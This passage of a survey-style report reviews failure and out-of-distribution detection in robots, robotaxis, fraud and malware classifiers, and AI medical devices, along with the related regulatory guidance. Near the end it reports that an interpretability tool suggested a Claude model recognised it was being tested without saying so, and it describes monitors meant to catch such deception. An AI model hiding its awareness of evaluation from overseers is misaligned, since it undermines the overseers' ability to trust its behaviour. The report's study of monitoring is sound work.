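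The detector in *SAFE* is a small network that reads the VLA's internal activations as the robot works and predicts whether the attempt will fail. It learns from recorded attempts labeled as successes or failures. The researchers chose this design after plotting one VLA's activations and finding that failing attempts at different tasks clustered in the same region. They used conformal prediction to set the threshold so that a chosen share of successful attempts, such as 90%, stays below it throughout. As with the medical questions, that guarantee may not hold on a new kind of task.

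The detector was compared in simulation with scores that measure distance between activations. The table gives the AUROC for predicting failure on tasks that the detectors had not seen.

| VLA and set of tasks | Mahalanobis distance | Nearest-neighbour distance | Trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| π₀-FAST, LIBERO | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| π₀, LIBERO | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
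| π₀ (reproduction), SimplerEnv | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

On familiar tasks, Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.80, almost as good as the trained detector's 0.81. On new tasks it dropped 13 points while the trained detector dropped 3, as one would expect if the distance increases when the task is new as well as when the robot fails. But most of the trained detector's lead comes from two of the four tests, and in the other two at least one distance score was slightly better.

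Collecting failures can be expensive or dangerous, so *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) uses no failure data. It combines two signals. The first is the Mahalanobis distance between the VLA's current activations and those on its training data. This is computed separately for each step in the planned movement, and the largest value is the score. The second signal measures how much successive plans differ. A VLA plans a sequence of movements, carries out the first few and then plans again, so each new plan overlaps with the unused part of the old one. The score is the average gap between the two plans where they overlap, divided by how far the robot moves in the new plan over that stretch.

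Suppose the old plan put the robot's hand at 10, 12 and 14 centimetres over the next three steps. A new plan of 10, 12 and 13 has an average gap of 0.33 from the old one and a range of 3, and dividing the gap by the range gives a score of 0.11. A new plan of 10, 9 and 8 has an average gap of 3 and a range of 2, so it scores 1.5. A single change of plan may be justified, so the method averages the score over time and reacts only to persistent disagreement. It raises an alarm when either signal passes its threshold.

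The better signal depended on the task in tests on real robots, with about 80 attempts for each. The researchers measured the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. When the π₀.₅ model handled blocks, plan consistency scored 0.95 and distance 0.73. When a smaller model, X-VLA, worked with a drawer, plan consistency scored 0.83 and distance 0.90. Combining the signals scored 0.81 with the blocks and 0.91 with the drawer, so the combination is a safer choice for a developer who doesn't know which signal will work, but it can do worse than the right signal alone. A robot can fail in a familiar scene because its plans are erratic, and unfamiliarity is a poor sign of such failures.

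Both signals require little enough computation to run live, whereas the competing methods in the study needed 32 samples at every step. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes another signal that needs no labelled failures. The method slightly alters the VLA's parameters and measures how much the chosen actions change, much like measuring disagreement within an ensemble.

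More recent work returns to labelled failures to try to give earlier warnings. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector trained on the part of each attempt just before the failure. At the same false positive rate, it improved early detection by up to 30% over the strongest trained alternative. It also predicts the type of failure, which could help a robot choose a correction instead of stopping. The method sets limits on both missed failures and false alarms. On new tasks these limits held in up to 86% of runs, compared with at most 21% for other methods, so about one run in seven still broke a limit in the best setting.

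### The Waymo record

Unlike most of these experiments, incident records cover real traffic, but they seldom show why a vehicle acted as it did. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three of Waymo's driverless cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 in California on 5 November 2026. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes repeated entries into work zones and a widely shared video of a Waymo car trying to pass police who were holding back traffic.

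On 11 November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the restriction will last until Waymo corrects the problems. Waymo then stopped freeway rides across the country. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas. Potter notes that this was the second time in 2026 that highway safety problems had led Waymo to halt freeway rides in the state.

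The cars got into difficulty within their approved domain, since California had allowed them on freeways and roadworks are a normal part of freeway driving. The state responded by removing freeways from that domain. A map is enough to keep a car off a freeway, so this remedy needs no OOD detector.

The news accounts show where the cars went, but only the vehicles' logs could show what their software detected and why they entered the closure. The software may have treated the closure as an ordinary road, in which case a better detector might have helped. It may equally have detected the cones and planned a bad route past them, or flagged the scene and found nowhere safe to stop. Three cars entered the closure, which suggests a shared cause, since cars in one fleet normally run similar software.

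Comparing a robotaxi fleet's injury crashes per mile with those of human drivers can provide evidence about the safety of the whole service, but very little about any detector, because the result also depends on the cars' sensors, planning software and choice of routes, and on the absence of drunk or tired drivers.

A useful detector could barely change such a figure. Suppose a driverless fleet had 300 injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 1,000, a reduction of 70%. If a detector had prevented 20 crashes, the fleet would have had 320 without it, a reduction of 68%. A comparison with human drivers could not attribute those two points to the detector. Crash rates also leave out near misses, such as a car driving into a construction closure without hitting anything.

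Waymo could isolate a detector's effect by replaying recorded drives in simulation with the detector on and off. It could also run the detector on the road without letting it affect the car's driving, and record how often its flags came before a dangerous manoeuvre, how early they came, and how many the car could safely have ignored.

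## Evidence from finance and cybersecurity

Payments, network traffic and malicious software (malware) can change from week to week, much faster than roads or human anatomy. Some of this change comes from opponents who want the detector to fail. *Trident* (Saul, Chia et al., 2026) cites research showing that malware developers often submit early versions to public scanning services and rewrite them until no scanner flags them.

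Correct labels arrive late in finance. A cardholder may take weeks to notice a fraudulent payment, and a lender that predicts default within 12 months may have to wait a year to learn whether the prediction was right. In cybersecurity, analysts can label only a small share of the files they receive. Microsoft reported blocking 4.5 million new malware files a day in 2025, while *Transcending Transcend* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate that an average company can label 80 a day.

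Security researchers call nearly all such change "concept drift", though the term strictly means a change in P(y|x), the right answer for a given input. Barbero and colleagues use the term broadly because it is hard to tell how much of a classifier's error comes from each type of shift.

### Odd cases and gradual drift

A detector that scores one case at a time can look for unusual payments, but gradual drift can make it flag ordinary ones. Suppose a shop's online payments follow a bell curve with a mean of £50 and a standard deviation of £20. A bank fits a detector that flags the largest 1%, those above £96.50. The average payment then rises by £2 a month, and the bank never refits the detector.

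| Months since fitting | Average payment | False alarms per 10,000 payments |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | £50 | 100 |
| 6 | £62 | 420 |
| 12 | £74 | 1,300 |
| 24 | £98 | 5,300 |

The number of alarms grows much faster than the size of the payments, because the bulk of the bell curve is moving towards a fixed threshold. An analyst can't identify the cause from any single payment, since payments of £100 also occurred in the first month. But the average of 1,000 payments normally varies by only about £0.63, so testing a month's payments together could detect the first £2 rise.

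Refitting the detector every month would keep the false alarm rate near 1%. It would also add undetected fraud to the reference data, and a patient fraudster could change tactics slowly enough to look familiar each month.

### Suspicious events and unreliable models

A bank can use an unfamiliarity score to flag payments that may be fraudulent (anomaly detection) or payments that its fraud model may have misclassified (self-monitoring).

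Suppose a pensioner who has always paid in shops starts buying food online during a lockdown. An anomaly finder and a self-monitor could give this change the same score, but the bank would interpret it differently. The bank would take an anomaly finder's score as evidence against the customer and might block the card. If the score came from a self-monitor, it would be a reason to doubt the fraud model, which was trained on payments made before the lockdown, and the bank might ask a person to decide.

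The terms "anomaly detection" and "OOD detection" do not distinguish between detecting a bad event and detecting that the model is unreliable. *Large Language Models for Anomaly and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Xu and Ding, 2024) separates the two tasks by type of shift, covariate for anomalies and semantic for OOD inputs, but either type could indicate a bad event or an unreliable model.

### Intrusions that look ordinary

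*Outside the Closed World* (Sommer and Paxson, 2010) asked why anomaly detectors were common in research on network intrusions but rare in working security systems. It argued that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to past examples than at finding things unlike any of them. Normal network traffic also varies so much that unusual activity is often harmless. Each false alarm takes up an analyst's time, and an alert that traffic is unusual does not show whether it is an attack.

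Yang, Guo and colleagues point out in *CADE* that intrusion detectors trained only on normal traffic rely on the training data covering every normal case, an assumption that often fails once the detectors are in use.

Attacks can also use only known techniques, which AI may help attackers carry out faster, more cheaply and more persistently.

A detector that scores each request for novelty would find little unusual in such attacks. Software updates and rules for known attacks should offer more protection. A detector might still help if it scored activity over time, because 5,000 failed logins in an hour from the same address are unusual even though each one is ordinary. An attacker could respond by spreading the attempts over many addresses, and a faster attack leaves less time to act on a flag.

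### Rejecting malware that has drifted

Malware archives record when each file first appeared, so researchers can train a classifier on old files and test it on newer ones. In *Transcend*, Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues (2017) used this kind of comparison to look for signs that a classifier is becoming outdated before its decisions become consistently poor. Barbero and colleagues developed the method into Transcendent, a system that rejects individual verdicts.

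When the classifier labels an app as malware, Transcendent measures how poorly the app fits that class, α*, and compares it with known malware:

p = (known apps in the class with α ≥ α*) / (all known apps in the class)

If only 6 of 200 known malware apps fit as poorly as the new one, the p-value is 0.03. This is below a threshold of 0.05, so the system rejects the verdict and quarantines the app. The system tests apps labelled benign the same way against known benign apps, with a separate threshold.

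Barbero and colleagues tested three versions of Transcendent, a rejection method, on about 259,000 Android apps, a tenth of them malicious. They trained the classifier and set the rejection thresholds on apps from 2014, then measured performance for every month from 2015 to 2018. Without rejection, the F1 score averaged between 0.44 and 0.48 over the four years. On the apps that Transcendent accepted, it averaged between 0.76 and 0.95. Rejecting apps by the classifier's own probabilities gave 0.39 to 0.53.

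For two of the versions, F1 on the rejected apps was zero, so the classifier would have missed every malicious app among them. But F1 does not count benign apps that a classifier correctly clears. Rejections averaged about 26 a day, or roughly 38,600 over four years, while the dataset contained only 26,387 malicious apps. At least 12,000 of the rejected apps must therefore have been benign, and F1 does not show how many of those the classifier had labelled correctly.

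The same paper criticises the original test of Transcend, which imitated drift by joining two separate collections of apps. By a standard measure, the training and test malware in that test differed more than three times as much as in newer data that drifted naturally over time, which probably made the drifted apps easier to detect.

CADE looks for malware from new families, which are groups of related programs. It trains a network to compress each file's features into a few numbers, so that files from the same family lie close together and different families lie apart. For a new file, it measures the distance d_i to the centre of each known family i and computes

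S(x) = min_i |d_i − m_i| / MAD_i

Here m_i is the median distance of the family's own members from the centre, and MAD_i measures how much those distances typically vary. CADE flags a file as drifted if its score is above 3.5. If m_i is 2 and MAD_i is 0.5, a file at distance 5 scores 6 and is flagged. In a more varied family with the same median and a MAD_i of 1, it would score 3 and pass. Because the formula uses an absolute difference, a file at the centre of the first family would score 4 and also be flagged, much as the typicality test flags a plain grey image.

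Yang and colleagues tested CADE on eight families of Android malware, leaving one family at a time out of the training data. CADE detected the hidden family with an average F1 of 0.96, compared with 0.80 for Transcend. They then trained CADE on Windows malware from the security company Blue Hexagon, using files from August 2019 to early January 2020, and tested it on files from the following month.

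| Known families in training | New families in the test | Share of files from new families caught | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 165 | 98% | 0.97 |
| 10 | 160 | 94% | 0.95 |
| 15 | 155 | 80% | 0.87 |

CADE's performance fell as the number of known families grew, and a commercial product would have to cover far more than 15. Many of the false alarms were new variants of known families, which an analyst might still want to examine. The Android and Windows tests contained only malware, so they do not measure how many harmless programs CADE would flag.

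### A later test on newer apps

Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, tested both methods on newer Android apps. They trained ten classifiers on apps from 2021, gave each one 400 newly labelled apps a month, and reported results for July 2022 to December 2024. They also tested four versions of Transcendent. The table shows some of the sixteen combinations of classifier and score. The last column gives the share of a month's errors that fell among the 400 apps with the highest uncertainty; 400 apps chosen at random would capture 11.7%.

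| Classifier and score | F1, all apps | F1, accepted apps | Errors among the 400 most uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CADE, distance | 38.3% | 42.5% | 18.0% |
| CADE, softmax confidence | 38.3% | 2.7% | 21.4% |
| DeepDrebin (a neural network), softmax confidence | 38.5% | 31.1% | 30.3% |
| DeepDrebin, best version of Transcendent | 38.4% | 45.4% | 26.7% |
| DRMD (trained to classify and reject) | 43.5% | 43.6% | 30.6% |

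For every score, fewer than a third of the errors were among the 400 most uncertain apps. Rejecting apps lowered F1 on the accepted apps for nine of the sixteen combinations, because it removed correctly detected malware faster than it removed errors. All four versions of Transcendent raised F1 by 6 to 7 points, but F1 remained far below the levels in Barbero and colleagues' study.

CADE's distance was a particularly poor guide to errors. Among the 1% of apps that CADE rated most familiar, the classifier was wrong 16.8% of the time, about twice the typical rate for all apps. Many mistakes therefore lay close to known examples, contrary to CADE's assumption that they lie far away. *Going Proactive and Explanatory Against Malware Concept Drift* (2024) suggests that this happens because CADE computes its distance with a separate network, which can miss the patterns the classifier relies on.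 Guérin and colleagues found the same mismatch between unfamiliarity and error in image classifiers.

Even with monthly updates, every classifier lost between 0.8 and 1.6 points of F1 a month. Herzog and colleagues also reset each rejection threshold every month, using scores from the previous six months and aiming to reject about 400 apps. That target averaged 11.7% of arrivals, but actual rejection rates averaged between 8.9% and 23.6%, so resetting a threshold does not guarantee a predictable workload.

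These results do not directly contradict the earlier ones. Herzog and colleagues replaced Transcendent's label-based method of setting thresholds with one that uses no labels. On older collections of apps, they found much higher F1 scores and often little or no decline. Results can therefore depend heavily on the period and collection the malware comes from.

### Language models that read files and logs

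Much recent security work with language models aims to find attacks and does not check whether the model is reliable on a given input. Saul and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro reports of what programs did in a sandbox, an isolated system for running suspicious files. The model caught 96.2% of 500 malicious programs but also flagged 8.8% of 500 benign ones.

One false alarm illustrates Sommer and Paxson's argument. Gemini flagged a benign program partly because it changed the computer's internet proxy settings. Changing these settings is unusual, but 2.3% of the benign programs in the first month's data did it too.

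To reduce such errors, the researchers had Gemini write 13,998 detection rules based on what it flagged as suspicious. They discarded rules that didn't work properly or that matched any benign program in the first month, which left 8,648. Their system, Trident, takes a majority vote among the rules, Gemini's classification and a conventional classifier that examines each file without running it. The table gives averages over the following 12 months.

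| Detector | Malware caught | Benign programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 94.2% | 1.60% |
| Conventional classifier | 93.6% | 0.10% |
| Conventional classifier, retrained monthly | 95.8% | 0.08% |
| Trident | 96.4% | 0.03% |

The conventional classifier's F1 fell from 0.975 to 0.91 over the year, while Trident's was the same at the end as at the start. Attackers can easily alter a file's structure, but they have more difficulty changing what the malware does while still achieving its purpose. Choosing features that change slowly can therefore reduce the need to detect drift.

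The malware dated from 2019 and 2020, so Gemini might have seen it in training. Saul and colleagues therefore wrote new rules from malware first seen in 2026, after the model's knowledge cutoff, and these rules caught 93.9% of 589 further samples. They could not collect new benign programs, so this check did not measure current false alarms.

Most of the malware the rules missed had unusually short sandbox reports. Some programs had crashed, and others may have detected the sandbox and hidden their behaviour. A self-monitor could treat a short report as a sign that the system had too little evidence for a verdict, but the study did not test this.

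Other language-model systems also lost little accuracy over time. *AsmRAG* (2026), which looks up known malware with similar code, had an F1 of 0.968 on the earliest quarter of its test files and 0.951 on the latest, which was about 18 months newer than its reference data. A conventional classifier's F1 fell from 0.948 to 0.905. *MARD* (2026), a system of several LLM agents, kept its F1 above 84% on five years of Android apps.

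A threshold can still fail on files from a new source. The detector in *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (2026) showed no clear decline over nine months without retraining, although its models may have learned about malware from that period. On a different collection, the same threshold missed about half of the malware. The detector still ranked files usefully, so the paper recommends setting a new threshold for each source.

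Companies also use language models to search through logs, the records that computer systems keep of their own activity. *LLM4Log* (2026) describes the usual method, which divides a log into sessions or time windows, converts each into a form the model can use, and scores or labels it. Some models are trained only on normal logs, which effectively makes them OOD detectors. According to *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025), software updates keep changing what logs look like. An update could therefore cause many false alarms.

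Language models may cope better with such changes because they can interpret the wording of a log entry, but their robustness varies. *Towards Understanding LLM-Based Log Anomaly Detection* (2026) found that compressing the models had little effect on detection, but sensitivity to noise in the logs' structure, wording and labels differed. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) warns that naming specific signs of trouble in the prompt may change how a model classifies borderline entries.

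### Financial models under sudden change

The best-documented use of foundation models here is again finding suspicious records. *Foundation Models for Anomaly Detection* (Ren, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of journal entries, the individual records in a company's accounts, in which researchers used three language models to turn real entries into vectors and five conventional classifiers to look for anomalies. Such a system could help an auditor choose entries to examine. The study did not test whether the system could recognise entries it could not judge, such as those of a new client with unfamiliar accounting codes.

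A language model can also read rows of data directly and list the unusual ones. Ren and colleagues report that models sometimes match the wrong value to a row, list rows that do not exist, or label every row abnormal. A bank could catch some of these failures with simple checks on the output, without measuring familiarity.

In forecasting, the same error score can be used to detect unusual events or to detect that the model no longer fits the data, and these two uses are easily confused. SIGLLM uses a language model to forecast a series of numbers and flags points where the real values differ from the forecast. Suppose a model forecasts card spending of £10 million a day, usually to within £0.5 million, and actual spending is £6 million. If this happens once, a payment network may have failed, but if it continues for two weeks after a lockdown begins, the model probably no longer fits how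 people spend.

Credit models can fail without a visible change in their inputs. Suppose borrowers with a certain income and payment history default 2% of the time before a recession and 6% of the time during it. Their applications look the same, so an OOD detector that checks only the applications can't detect the change. The lender might notice it sooner from unemployment figures or missed first payments.

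There is little evidence on whether OOD detectors would have caught the errors that fraud or credit models made during the pandemic, or whether they can identify inputs that financial LLMs and time-series foundation models handle badly. One obstacle is that banks cannot freely publish their customers' records, whereas malware researchers share large timestamped archives.

A bank could run such a test privately by fitting a fraud model and a detector to payments from 2019, replaying those from 2020, and counting how many of the model's errors the detector flagged. The Android results suggest that the detector might miss many of them. Those classifiers received new labels every month, and more than two thirds of their errors still fell outside the 400 most uncertain apps. A fraud model would have to work with older labels if customers took weeks to report a theft.

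## What standards, regulators and developers say should follow a flag

A flag can prevent harm only if the system or a person responds to it usefully. Regulators, standards bodies and safety engineers have published advice on how to monitor AI systems and how to respond when a monitor finds a problem. This advice shows what they expect of developers, but not whether the detectors work.

### OOD detection in a safety case

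A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and environment. The developer starts with safety requirements for the whole system, works out what each machine-learning component must achieve, and collects evidence that it does. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews how OOD detection can contribute at each stage.

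| Stage | Use of OOD detection |
|---|---|
| Specification | Define the limits of the system's domain, set a measurable target for the detector, and plan what happens after a flag |
| Data collection | Find gaps in the data and examples that don't belong there |
| Training and testing | Find regions where the model is unreliable, and help decide whether the system is ready for release |
| Operation | Flag single inputs and gradual shifts, and prompt updates to the model, the detector and the safety case |

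The target for a detector should be a pair of numbers, such as 95% recall at a 2% false positive rate, because nobody can test a requirement for "a robust OOD detector".

The liver-scan study from MD Anderson shows how much evidence such an argument can require. Suppose a hospital wants to claim that fewer than 1 scan in 1,000 produces a badly wrong outline that the detector misses. The best detector in that study missed no failures in 400 internal scans, but the true rate could still be as high as about 7.5 in 1,000. The hospital would need about 3,000 scans without a missed failure to support its claim. It would also need evidence that reviewers correct the outlines the detector flags.

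Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign reader in a car built for Europe to show that errors can have different causes. A Chinese sign is outside the car's operational design domain, so the car should not rely on the reader there. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the training data may contain too few examples of it, in which case the developer should collect more. If the model failed to learn a sign that was in its training data, the developer has to change the training. An OOD detector might miss this problem because the sign would resemble the training data.

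The same review criticises researchers who equate "OOD" with "unsafe". However, a safety case assumes a particular domain, so the developer has no evidence that the system will safely handle inputs from outside that domain. This is a reason to respond cautiously to a flag even when the model may be right.

### What regulators ask developers to monitor

A duty to monitor a system is different from a duty to detect OOD inputs. A hospital that tracks its model's error rate each month is monitoring the model, even if it never holds back an unusual scan. A detector that holds back unusual scans could still miss a rise in errors on ordinary ones.

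In draft guidance from January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that manufacturers of AI-enabled medical devices plan how to detect changes in a device's performance after it goes on sale. The plan may also cover possible causes, such as shifts in input data, changes in the patient population and corrupted records. A manufacturer could follow this advice by comparing groups of patients over time, without scoring individual cases. The draft's cybersecurity advice is closer to OOD detection because it suggests strict checks that inputs match expected patterns, as a defence against attackers who alter them.

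Whether a manufacturer needs a monitoring plan depends on how the device reaches the market. The FDA generally does not require a plan for a device that is substantially equivalent to an existing device. It may require one for all devices of a new type, and may make one a condition of approval for devices that need full premarket approval. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions with or without a plan. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency's priorities for the year from October 2026 include drafting advice on generative AI and finalising the draft.

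The FDA (2026) also published a discussion paper on generative AI devices in August. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists the monitoring methods the FDA paper suggests: repeating benchmark tests, having clinicians review a sample of outputs, and watching for declining performance. These methods could reveal that a device is getting worse, but would not stop an individual bad output from reaching a patient.

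According to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the paper also raises the possibility of monitoring the underlying foundation model. This matters for OOD detection because a supplier's update could change the model's activations, and a detector fitted to the old activations might then flag ordinary inputs or miss unusual ones.

The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the agency has been reluctant to do this in practice, and that the monitoring proposals may require new legal powers. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is neither draft nor final guidance. According to RAPS's *GenAI*, it drew more than 500 comments with conflicting advice.

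Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that human overseers can monitor them, including by "detecting and addressing anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". An OOD detector could help overseers do this, but the article does not require one.

The organisation that uses the system must also give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to *EU AI Act Human Oversight*. A hospital would therefore struggle to justify sending flags to someone who has no power to stop the output. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that "effective" oversight remains difficult to define and to test for.

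These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and postponed most high-risk duties, which had been due to start in August 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives 27 July 2026 as the date the amendment took effect. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives separate new dates for stand-alone systems and for those built into regulated products. The National Law Review puts credit assessment in the stand-alone group and medical devices among the regulated products. The European Commission must also publish guidance on monitoring systems after sale, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

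*CoDANN II*, a technical report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the company Daedalean, covers OOD inputs as part of safety assessment. It also discusses runtime monitoring and OOD detection for a system that detects other aircraft.

EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The proposal sets out a general framework for trustworthy AI. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* describes plans for a second proposal in 2026 that would apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

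Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, finds that EASA's framework sets high-level objectives but gives limited guidance on turning assumptions about a system's operation into requirements for its neural network. Defining the operational domain is particularly difficult, and until a developer has defined it, nobody can test whether a detector flags when an aircraft has left that domain.

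Two international standards apply to road vehicles. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of AI in vehicles. ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as when a camera system works as designed but misreads a scene. It asks developers to reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazardous situations. An OOD detector could help find unknown situations in recorded drives, but it would rank them by how unfamiliar they are rather than how dangerous.

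| Document | Legal force | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | Nonbinding | Draft; the FDA aims to finalise it by about October 2027 |
| FDA paper on generative AI devices | None | Comments closed on 19 October 2026 |
| AI Act: stand-alone high-risk systems | Binding | Duties start on 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act: high-risk systems in regulated products | Binding | Duties start on 2 August 2028 |
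| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Proposal | Three-month consultation began in November 2025 |
| ISO 21448 | Voluntary standard | Published in 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary specification | Published in 2024 |

### What happens to one flagged report

Suppose a hospital uses a vision-language model to draft reports on chest X-rays. The hospital buys a new portable scanner, and the detector gives one of the scanner's first images a score above the threshold. The system holds the draft back from the patient's record. Hodge and colleagues say a system can respond to an alert by asking a person to intervene or by switching to a safe fallback with reduced performance. The hospital's system can also refuse to provide a draft.

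| Response | When it makes sense | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal: a radiologist writes the report without a draft | The input is outside the intended use, such as an X-ray of a foot | The hospital loses the time a draft would have saved |
| Fallback: a simpler tool checks for a few urgent conditions | The patient may need treatment before a radiologist is free | The tool checks for less, and the image may be unfamiliar to it too |
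| Human review: a radiologist checks the image and the draft | The input is within the intended use but looks unusual | The patient waits, and the radiologist may accept a wrong draft |

Human review suits this image, because the hospital bought the scanner for chest X-rays. Urgent cases should go to the front of the queue, since a delay could do more harm than a poor draft. The radiologist could also read the image before seeing the draft, which might reduce overreliance on the model.

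The system then logs the case. A useful record contains the image, its score, the threshold, the versions of the model and detector, the response, the time taken and the radiologist's verdict. The hospital can use these records to calculate what share of flagged drafts were wrong. The log contains no verdicts on drafts that the detector passed, so radiologists would also have to check a random sample of those drafts for the hospital to estimate recall.

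If the draft was correct, the hospital can add the image to the reference data, as Feng and colleagues did with harmless Swahili conversations. It should set aside some of the new scanner's images for resetting the threshold. It should also rerun the detector on stored examples of wrong drafts, because the wider reference data may make it miss some it used to catch. If the draft was wrong, the hospital should send it to the developer as a labelled failure.

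A correct draft doesn't always justify expanding the reference data. Suppose the hospital's safety case covers only adults, and the model happens to draft a good report on a child's X-ray. Adding that image would make the detector less likely to flag other children's X-rays, although the hospital has no evidence that the model reads them reliably.

Some harmless differences have nothing to do with the task. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. It should work normally under a black ceiling, but a general detector may keep flagging the images. Adding examples of black ceilings would fix that case, while a detector that ignored features irrelevant to collisions would avoid all false alarms of this kind.

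### Who sets the threshold

The FDA's draft asks manufacturers to describe any settings that users can change, including alert thresholds. It asks them to state who can change each setting, what training that person needs, and whether the change affects one patient, one site or a whole hospital network.

Suppose the hospital's model drafts 1,000 reports a day and 20 contain a serious error. Assume that the detector separates wrong drafts from correct ones with an AUROC of 0.90, that its scores for the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, and that each review takes five minutes. This AUROC is optimistic, because many detectors predict errors poorly.

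| False positive rate | Drafts held per day | Wrong drafts caught | Review time per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16 | 6 | 1.3 hours |
| 5% | 60 | 11 | 5 hours |
| 20% | 213 | 17 | 18 hours |

Moving from 5% to 20% catches five or six more wrong drafts but takes nearly 13 more hours of a radiologist's time. One person working eight hours could review 96 drafts, so at 20% the backlog would grow by about 117 a day. Hodge and colleagues argue that in safety-critical systems, not missing OOD inputs matters more than a high AUROC, but warn that too many false alarms slow the system down and make operators distrust it.

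If the manufacturer fixes the threshold, every hospital uses a setting the manufacturer has tested, but the same setting can produce very different workloads, as the liver study found with internal and external scans. A hospital manager can match the threshold to local scanners and staffing, but may be tempted to raise it when staff are short, which would let more errors through. If each radiologist can change it, a patient's protection depends on who is on duty.

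As a compromise, the manufacturer could test several settings and let the hospital choose among them. In its draft, the FDA allows for this by asking manufacturers to describe any predefined operating points and the performance expected at each. The hospital would still have to check the false positive rate on its own patients.

### What developers disclose about their monitors

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team writes that some of the company's production monitors are based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

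In a published study, Anthropic trained Claude to translate its own internal activity into readable text. *AI Safety at the Frontier* describes a tool of this kind, called a natural language autoencoder. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool's descriptions suggested that the model recognised it was being tested, although the model did not say so in its answers.

Such a tool describes what a model appears to represent, so it could reveal a familiar kind of deception that an OOD detector would not flag. The description also gives a reviewer more information than an unfamiliarity score, though a wrong description could mislead the reviewer.

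Harrison.ai states in its disclosure that its system rejects inputs it identifies as OOD. To judge how much any of these monitors contributes to safety, an outsider would need to know how many failures it catches, how often it flags acceptable cases, and what staff do with the flags. Developers have a reason to keep exact thresholds secret, because attackers could use them to test which inputs get through. Yearly totals of flags, reviews and confirmed failures would help attackers much less.
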